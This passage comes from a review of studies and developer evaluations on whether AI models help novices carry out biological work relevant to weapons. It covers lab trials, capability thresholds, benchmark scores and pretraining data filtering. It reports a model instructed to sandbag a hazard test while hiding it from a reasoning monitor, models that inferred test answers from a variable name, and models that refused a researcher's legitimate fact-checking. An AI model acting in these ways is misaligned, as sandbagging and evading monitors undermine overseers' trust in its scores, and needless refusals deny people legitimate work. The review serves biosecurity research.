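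Cloning was also the task on which models helped the Boston novices least, even though those novices had GPT-5 for the last weeks of the trial. The two studies differ too much to establish that the novices' ability, rather than the model's, limited their results. The scientists began with a procedure that already worked and tried to improve a number they could measure, while the novices had to get a procedure to work for the first time. Most of the novices' sessions took place before GPT-5 was available. OpenAI's experiment also had no group of scientists working without the model, so it is unknown how much of the improvement the scientists would have found on their own.

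It does show that a general model can give advice that works in a laboratory when trained people carry it out and report back accurately. A novice's report may be less reliable. Someone who does a step badly without noticing will tell the model that the step was done, and the model will suggest other causes for the failure.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

After the trial, some people thought the result confirmed that laboratory work depends on know-how that cannot be written down, and others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. The first view implies that better models will help novices only a little, while the second implies that the help should grow as general capability rises.

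The argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier rests on the difference between knowing what to do and being able to do it. The Los Alamos researchers write that in biology, skill is often the main obstacle for an untrained person. A model can describe healthy cells, but a person has to recognise them under the microscope. In the Boston trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn such skills better by watching a demonstration than by reading. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less helpful than they had expected, while the people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

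SecureBio's scientists put the opposite case in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
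| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgment, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier, but they think people lump it together with basic skills, which many beginners pick up quickly, and so overestimate the combined obstacle. They point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and to the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter the iGEM competition for engineered organisms each year. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse would need only the basic skills, so inexperience gives the public little protection.

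The examples are weaker evidence than the estimates, because biology students and iGEM teams have teachers, working protocols and people nearby who have done the work before, all of which the Boston participants lacked. We can infer little about how many people could learn alone from the number who learn with help. The examples do show that ordinary people have the manual ability to do the work.

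The trial offers a rough check on the table. By the end, about 80% of participants could measure liquids accurately, and more than half of those without models could keep cells alive through several generations. The second result surprised Hong and colleagues, who had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. Both results fit Jia and colleagues' estimate that such skills take weeks to learn without supervision. The low success rates on the longer tasks also fit, since 156 hours is about four working weeks and the estimate in the table for learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably is months.

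The pattern of results also suggests that handwork was not the main limit on how much the models helped. If tacit knowledge were the limit, models should help most with work done at a computer and least with work that depends on touch and sight. The trial found something closer to the opposite. The clearest gain was in growing cells, and the group with models did slightly worse on cloning, which begins with a computer task. Chance may account for some of this, because neither difference was significant on the main analysis. But the reanalysis found that the models gave workable instructions for a routine procedure and bad answers to a harder technical question, which would explain the pattern.

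The same reanalysis also provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Of the 29 people who had the right materials and a workable method, having got past the wrong advice or never received it, 17 still did not complete the cloning task. Some probably made mistakes at the bench, while others may have run out of time. Practical skill was clearly still a barrier for beginners in 2025, though a lower one than the original count implied.

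People may also have been poor at using the models. Forty per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to show a model that can interpret images. But more use did not clearly lead to more success. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users had 1.39 times the odds of growing cells successfully, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. They read this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the interval is wide enough to be consistent with a strong link.

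*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Boston trial did not find that prior experience in biology changed the effect on growing cells. But all its participants had little such experience, so the trial could hardly have shown the effect of a few years of training.

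Expert judgment is the part of tacit knowledge that both sides take seriously, and models have not mastered it either. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what each laboratory actually decided. A sensible alternative could therefore lose points, so the score may somewhat understate the models' judgment.

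The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist could easily supply such a hint, but a novice would not know that one was needed. Similarly, Esvelt found in 2025 that a model gave a good analysis to a questioner who knew the subject and a poor one to people who didn't.

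### Laboratory work with 2026 models

More than a year after the 2025 Boston trial ended, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The September review still relies on that trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. The main result on what people can do at the bench therefore comes from models several generations old, and models' VCT scores have risen a good deal since the trial.

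Studies of newer models in laboratory work have not involved novices. In *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory's robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same month, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than multiple-choice questions are, but they do not require anyone to act on the agents' answers.

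Automation could make the argument about tacit knowledge matter less, because a person who can hand the practical work to a machine does not need to learn it. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, agrees that such laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need, but notes that people built and configured this one, prepared its supplies, dealt with several breakdowns and interpreted some of the results. The work still required expertise, even if the person making the request did not have to provide it. The experiments used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and the AutoDNA study did not measure how much a novice could achieve.

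A repeat of the Boston trial would answer the question more directly, and Active Site says it is committed to running the method again as models change. The results would be the first to show whether a more capable generation of models helps novices more in the laboratory. With about 77 people in each group, a repeat would again have trouble detecting anything short of a very large rise in the number who finish, so how far each person got would probably be more informative than that number.

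## What developers found from one model to the next

AI companies test each major model before release, and some tests measure whether people do better at biology with the model's help. The companies publish the results in system cards, long documents that accompany a release. One company's cards could in principle show results from the same trial on successive models, which independent studies lack. But developers run these tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, and they have often changed the tests.

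Those decisions depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two for biology:

| | Help with known threats | Help with new threats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | CB-2: the model can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
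| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help | Critical: the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has reported on people working with several generations of its Claude models. The trials up to Claude Mythos Preview included a comparison group that had only the internet, but in the two most recent exercises all participants worked with a model.

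| Model | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Novices | Written attack plan | Internet only | Small benefit, and even the best plan had critical mistakes |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Non-specialists | Written plan for acquiring a weapon | Internet only | 63% against 25%, about 2.5 times as high |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Biologists with PhDs | Written virology task | Internet only | 1.97 times as high |
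| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 biologists with PhDs | Written biology protocols | Internet only | 0.64 against 0.37, about 1.7 times as high |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Five biologists with PhDs, paired with experts in language models | Plan to protect a crop from disease, in 16 hours | Plant disease specialists against general microbiologists | Graders could not reliably tell the two apart |
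| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 16 people in each of two scenarios | Research reports, in 16 hours | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model | 15 working days |

These results don't form a trend. The ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.97 to 1.7 while the models improved, but Anthropic also changed the tasks and replaced non-specialists with biologists, who do better than non-specialists when working without a model. The last two rows don't measure uplift, because nobody did the work without a model.

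A good score without a model also limits the ratio, as it did for growing cells in the Boston trial. If 100% is the maximum, a group that starts at 37% can multiply its score by at most 2.7. Epoch AI noticed a related problem in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic had said that a fivefold gain would mean significant additional risk, but five times the internet-only group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic had published neither the marking scheme nor the range of possible scores, so outsiders could not tell whether a score of 125% was possible.

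Accounts of the Mythos Preview results also differ. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests, gives a score of 0.68 for people who used the model as an agent and 0.27 for those without it, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 1.7. The two pairs of figures may come from different trials, since Anthropic ran one on a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic scenario. The scores with a model are almost the same in both pairs, so most of the gap between the ratios comes from the comparison groups. The ratios alone therefore give a misleading impression of how much the model's help varied.

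The virology trial allows a better comparison because it tested two models on the same task. According to *Section 2*, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This drop of about a third is the closest Anthropic's published results come to showing that people get more help from a more capable model. Mythos Preview's own score on the VCT, 57.4%, only matched or slightly exceeded those of earlier Claude models. People's results may therefore have improved more than the VCT scores would suggest, though with about 33 biologists spread over several conditions, a few unusually able people could account for part of the difference.

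### Expert ratings of the later Claude models

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 relies heavily on expert judgment. Experts tried to develop dangerous scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower, although Anthropic considers it modestly more capable.

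Such ratings vary widely between reviewers. Two of the chemists compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. A half-point difference between two models could easily result from a change of reviewers.

The crop exercise, run with the company Frontier Design Group, tested whether a model could make up for missing expertise. Five teams, two with plant disease specialists and three with general microbiologists, worked on a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise.

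Five teams are too few to establish that. Two specialist teams can be placed among five ranks in ten ways, and only one puts both at the top, so if all the teams were equally good, at least one generalist team would still outrank a specialist team nine times in ten. This would also happen often if specialists had a moderate advantage. The exercise also cannot show that the model closed the gap, because no teams worked without it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people's impressions of how much models help have been unreliable as far back as RAND's first exercise.

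*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes graders' estimates that reproducing the teams' reports without the newest model, Mythos 5.2, would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Counting the teams' 16 hours as two working days, the estimated speed-up rose from about 4 times to 7.5 times. That would be a large improvement between two models released within months of each other, but nobody tested the estimates by reproducing the reports without the models.

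The reports were also not very practical, and none had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic had made similar criticisms of Mythos 5.1, which gave optimistic plans, played down real obstacles until challenged, and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to question the model caught these errors, but others carried them forward, so novices would benefit less than experts from the same answers.

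### How Anthropic's thresholds moved

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a step it described as precautionary and provisional. It said models' relevant knowledge had kept improving to the point where "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Epoch AI points out that Claude 3 Opus, a model from the previous year, had not met even the most conservative of Anthropic's biological thresholds.

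Later decisions used the same reasoning. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, but that Mythos 5.1 gets the same protections as models the company had "conservatively treated" as passing, because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable. A model can therefore receive the rating for being better overall than an earlier model that received it, with no new evidence about novices. This approach assumes that biological risk rises with general capability. The assumption is sensible as a safety rule, but it means the resulting ratings can't serve as evidence that biology performance rises with general capability.

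It has become harder to judge whether models reach the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, mainly because of its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch, but still applied the extra limits on dual-use biology that it had chosen for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though it was uncertain how limited.

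These verdicts are not strictly comparable either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes, so "below CB-2" may have meant something slightly different for Mythos 5 than for later models.

Critics doubt that the current tests would show when a model crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below it but wants Anthropic to say what result would have put the model above it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for CB-2 since at least May 2026. It also argues that one existing test, which involves modelling RNA sequences, may understate the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the test, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and a fixed allowance of text. The review estimates that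 the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

Precaution can also reduce how much evidence developers collect. Anthropic says it may skip laborious work such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, and may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This is reasonable, but the company has less reason to measure uplift precisely once it has assumed that uplift exists.

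### OpenAI's "High" rating

In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected to rate some future models High in biology. It first gave a system that rating in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software. OpenAI said it chose the rating as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In about a year, the rating spread from OpenAI's most capable system to its cheaper models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives it to the flagship model Sol, the less expensive Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest of the three. In August 2026 OpenAI also gave it to updated versions of Sol and Luna, in a release that changed the default model for free ChatGPT users. We would expect this spread if biology performance rises with general capability, because small models also improve from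 one generation to the next.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows in more detail how the company reaches the rating. OpenAI thinks novices struggle most with laboratory skills, tacit knowledge and practical problem-solving, so it tests models on these with four sets of questions. For three sets, the warning level is the 80th-percentile score among the experts tested. For the other, on tacit knowledge, it is the score a model would get by choosing the experts' most common answer to every question.

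OpenAI reports each score twice, once with refused questions counted as wrong and once with them counted as right. The last column, calculated from those two scores, excludes refused questions.

| Test | Warning level | Refusals wrong | Refusals right | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 56% | 63% | 60% |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41% | 45% | 43% |
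| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% | 86% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36% | 48% | 63% | 57% |

GPT-6 Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests. On tacit knowledge, the result depends on how refusals are counted. Its two scores on the 60-question test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Excluding the refused questions, it answered 38 of 44 correctly, which is still above the experts' level.

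The exception is ProtocolQA, on which Astra did worse than a strong human expert however its refusals are counted. The earlier GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8%, so this ability seems to have barely changed while OpenAI's models improved at most other things. Saturation can't explain the apparent lack of progress, because scores on the test still have room to rise. By contrast, OpenAI thinks the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols may be saturated and is considering dropping both.

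Counting refusals as correct answers is a safe way to set an upper limit on a model's ability, but a bad way to track ability from one model to the next. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 5, while its successor answers 50 correctly and refuses 25. The upper limit rises from 65% to 75%, but accuracy on the questions each model answered rises only from 63% to 67%. With refusals counted as correct, some of Astra's scores rose sharply, but OpenAI warns that most of the increase came from safety training that made the model refuse more often.

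### Biology and cybersecurity came apart

For the Critical level, OpenAI looks for signs that a model could help design new biological threats. It uses harmless stand-ins, mostly predictions of laboratory results that nobody has published, so the answers cannot be in the training data. GPT-6 Astra stayed short of every threshold:

| What the model predicts | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
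|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble (rank correlation) | 0.60 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function (share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well virus particles that cannot reproduce enter cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (error, so lower is better) | 9.40 | not given | 13.13 |

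A version of Astra without safeguards got similar scores, so refusals don't explain the shortfall. OpenAI also ran two older design tests for the last time. Astra scored 0% on one, compared with Sol's 7.6%, and 11.3% on the other, compared with Sol's 13.7%. On the five tests with scores for both models, Astra did clearly better than Sol on one, about the same on two and worse on two.

OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls the thresholds preliminary. It also gave a reason to distrust one of the old tests. Each question had one right answer among five, which the models were not supposed to know, but some intermediate versions of the model worked it out from the name of a variable in the test software.

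The same release was a large step forward in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in this area, because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra broke out of 10 of 22 protected software environments in one test, compared with 1 for Sol. It also solved 99.2% of problems within four attempts on a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

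The ratings alone do not prove that biology is behind, because "Critical" marks a different level of difficulty in each field. The changes between the two models are better evidence. Between Sol's release in July 2026 and Astra's in September, OpenAI's models became far better at breaking into software but did not improve on most of these biology prediction tests. This would be surprising if a single underlying ability determined performance in every field, as in Epoch AI's "deep" explanation.

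The most likely reason is that models have different opportunities to learn in the two fields. A computer can check within moments whether an attack on a program has worked, so developers can let a model practise on an enormous number of examples. Finding out whether a mutation changes a protein often takes an experiment. Righetti and colleagues' point about AlphaFold, whose training data took decades of laboratory work, suggests that better programming alone won't remove that limit.

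Astra did improve on biology tasks that consist mainly of software work. SecureBio, which tested the model before its release, had it rebuild specialised biological AI models from the papers describing them. The version of Astra without safeguards reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested to produce plausible protein designs within its design task's time and computing limits. But Astra scored lower than Sol on questions about human pathogens (65.9% to 66.5%) and rare specialist knowledge (61.6% to 67.6%). The agent studies showed the same pattern.

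### New tests for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next major model in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several unfamiliar tests that came with it. One of them, Bio-Probe, tests scientific judgment using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. A model that did this well could help researchers choose which experiments to run, a task that was the main weakness of the agents in *LabBench*.

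The results are private, so the model cannot have memorised them. But 21 experiments are very few. If a model made one yes-or-no prediction for each and got 14 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 45% to 83%, so it might be no better than chance. Bio-Probe would need many more experiments to show whether one model had better judgment than the last.

Another test, EUREKA-Bench, measures how well a model invents new methods for predicting biological data, with separate grades for the methods' accuracy and novelty. OpenAI treats novelty as a possible early sign of threats that are hard to foresee.

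The third test is a simulated laboratory built by Sequitur Research. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, check the results in two stages and deal with mistakes. In a real laboratory, the work would take weeks. The model got no help after the start, and the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. The test is closer to real laboratory work than a set of questions is, because an early error affects everything that follows. It still leaves out the hands-on work that caused many failures in Boston. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

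OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts like those someone without specialist knowledge might write. They concluded that it was weak at coming up with threats and at combining known concepts creatively. Anthropic's reviewers had found much the same in Mythos 5.1, which kept returning to one design however they phrased the request. So two companies' most capable models shared this weakness in 2026, even though both had far more virology knowledge than the models of 2024.

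### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

Companies gave most of these ratings because they could not rule out that a model had passed a threshold. Showing that a model passes the lower threshold would require evidence that people with little training achieve much more with it. A company can apply the safeguards without that evidence, once its tests no longer give good grounds for believing that the model falls short.

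The difference makes sense if a missed danger costs much more than an unnecessary safeguard. If the harm from releasing an unguarded dangerous model is H and the cost of guarding a harmless one is C, a company should act when the probability of danger, p, satisfies

p × H > (1 − p) × C

If, as a made-up example, the harm from a High model without safeguards were 100 times the cost of the safeguards, they would be worthwhile once the probability that the model is High exceeded about 1%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a company reasoning this way could rate a model High while thinking it very probably isn't. A precautionary rating is therefore weak evidence of what the company believes the model can do.

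A rating can change just because models have saturated the benchmarks that companies used to rely on for reassurance, whether or not novices can do anything new with the models. The dates on which companies applied their thresholds are therefore weak evidence of how fast uplift has grown.

Low scores can also be hard to trust. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose on WMDP, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The model was following instructions, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the biology scores were faked. But it does mean that a low score from a very capable model is less reassuring than the same score from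 a weaker one.

### What the evaluations measure

In June 2025, soon after Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Opus 4, Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Most of the benchmarks were close to saturation. Epoch AI considered the VCT much more informative than the others. It also objected to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors planted in a published procedure, because someone planning harm could look up the correct version.

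Outsiders knew very little about most of the remaining tests. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed marking scheme for a dangerous task would help an attacker. But Epoch AI thought companies were also leaving out harmless information, such as the range of possible scores and how hard the testers had tried to get good answers from the model. It noted that companies may have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, since a worrying result creates extra work, and it put more trust in outside testers.

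The companies' tests also could not resolve two of the sceptics' main objections, that an attacker needs manual skill and access to a laboratory. Epoch AI thought people exaggerated the importance of manual skill, but agreed that only physical trials could settle the matter. The Boston trial has since provided some evidence on skill, but none on access, because the researchers supplied the laboratory.

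Epoch AI nevertheless judged that Anthropic had been largely right to act. The tests made it plausible that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, and no available evidence ruled this out, though the tests were not strong evidence for it.

Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because a company rarely runs its competitors' private tests. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI thought o4-mini and Opus 4 were about equally capable in general, but could not say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's acquisition trial. It found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any biological tests.

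Google DeepMind published less than Anthropic or OpenAI at that time. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company judged that the model had not reached Google's "critical capability level" for helping people with few resources develop such weapons. Gemini models were by then scoring well above virologists on the VCT. OpenAI had already rated ChatGPT agent High, and Anthropic had been applying its stricter protections for six months. The three companies set different thresholds and required different amounts of evidence to decide that a model had crossed them, so their verdicts don't show that Google's model was the weakest at biology.

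Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who worked on biodefence for many years, reviews this evidence more broadly in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026). He examines what biosecurity tests measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk, covering human trials, screening of DNA orders and companies' safety policies as well as benchmarks. Developers' cards illustrate this gap. Passing an expert's score on written questions leads to a High rating, but actual harm also depends on a person's intentions, their skill in using the model, their access to equipment and the model's safeguards, and the cards measure only some of these.

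### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers have a good practical reason not to wait for better evidence. If a company waited for each model to go through a trial like the one in Boston, it would learn the result after millions of people had been using the model for months. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it was unsure how gains on its tests translated into real uplift, and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill. The safeguards could be in place while those studies ran.

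There is also some evidence of attempted misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Most trials have studied novices, whereas this case shows that people with training do take such work to a model. It does not show how much the model helped them.

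The burden of the safeguards falls mainly on legitimate researchers. Turner gave up on using AI agents to fact-check his review after nearly every model refused because of the subject. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the aim was to stop blocking harmless work, and that virology and toxicology remained off limits. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar division for the 5.2 models. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

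## Models trained to know less biology

The WMDP correlation showed that knowledge of hazardous biology rises with general capability in ordinary training, but the two may be separable. Researchers can test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the hazardous material. If the model that never saw the material does just as well at everything else, developers can build a generally capable model without that knowledge. If it does worse at everything, or learns the biology anyway, the two are much harder to separate.

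The main method is pretraining data filtering. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Filtering removes certain documents from the collection before the model is trained on them.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a two-stage filter to remove hazardous biology from the training data. First, a language model compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple search flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the total. A small classifier (a model that sorts documents into categories) then read the flagged documents and cleared the ones it judged harmless. The strictest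 version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. Every version added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions, but they had to fix the test first, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and checked which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

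| | No filter | Strict filter | Mixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The mixed filter was strict for the first 500 billion tokens and used the classifier for the last 50 billion.

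When the answer options were hidden, the strict filter lowered the model's score to the level of guessing. When the options were shown, the filter reduced the model's lead over guessing by only about 42%, from 18.0 points to 10.4. A model that can compare the options may be able to rule some out using ordinary biology or test-taking habits, so it can keep part of its score on a factual test without knowing the facts being tested.

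General ability barely changed. The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the mixed filter barely lowered it. The mixed filter's average is higher mostly because the score on one reading comprehension test rose by 7 points. Removing virology is unlikely to improve a model's reading comprehension, so differences of a few points between these models can evidently have other causes, and the small loss on MMLU may not be due to filtering either.

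O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. They made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand a biological text and use it. The researchers point out that if the information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. But a filtered model could still help a novice who can find a paper but not understand it.

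These were weak models even for 2025. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology test, and they did not train any of the models to follow instructions. All the biology questions were multiple-choice and about facts.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

In the same month, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score each training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed documents that scored above a chosen threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one with the filter and one without.

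Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% at what Anthropic calls a "medium" model size. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering cut that lead to 5.8 points, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. Anthropic gives one score for all its WMDP questions, so readers can't tell how much of the drop was in biology. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss.

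Choosing the right documents to filter out is hard. The classifier that did best on test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole collection, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute. The resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real ones.

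### Does filtering still work as models grow?

Researchers in the main 2026 studies trained language models no larger than O'Brien and colleagues' models, but they trained them in several sizes, which makes it possible to look for a trend.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little dangerous ability to measure, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. With whole documents removed, the largest models predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with about 30 times less computation. With only the medical words and phrases removed, the equivalent reduction was more than 7,000-fold. Both effects grew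 with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to guessing.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from other texts. As models grow, more of their improvement comes from learning the subject itself, so a model that has never seen the subject falls further behind. When comparing sizes, however, they removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language but kept virology. They tested removing virology only at 800 million parameters.

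Filtering also has to be thorough. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the filter missed much of what it should have removed, and the filtered models predicted the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model had 85% of the way through its training. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. They warn that the trend could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

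The most informative result on viruses comes from protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in their training data. They used a rank correlation to compare the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements.

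| | Gain in correlation from smallest to largest model, no filter | The same gain, viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on viral proteins. They still made 36% of the normal gain (confidence interval 13% to 60%) on proteins of a kind absent from their training data, presumably because they had learned rules that apply to all proteins. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families.

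If every developer filtered in the same way and the same pattern held for language models, larger models would still score higher on hazardous biology than smaller ones. The rank correlation between biology scores and general capability could then stay high even though all the biology scores were lower. It would weaken if only some developers filtered.

### Unlearning after training

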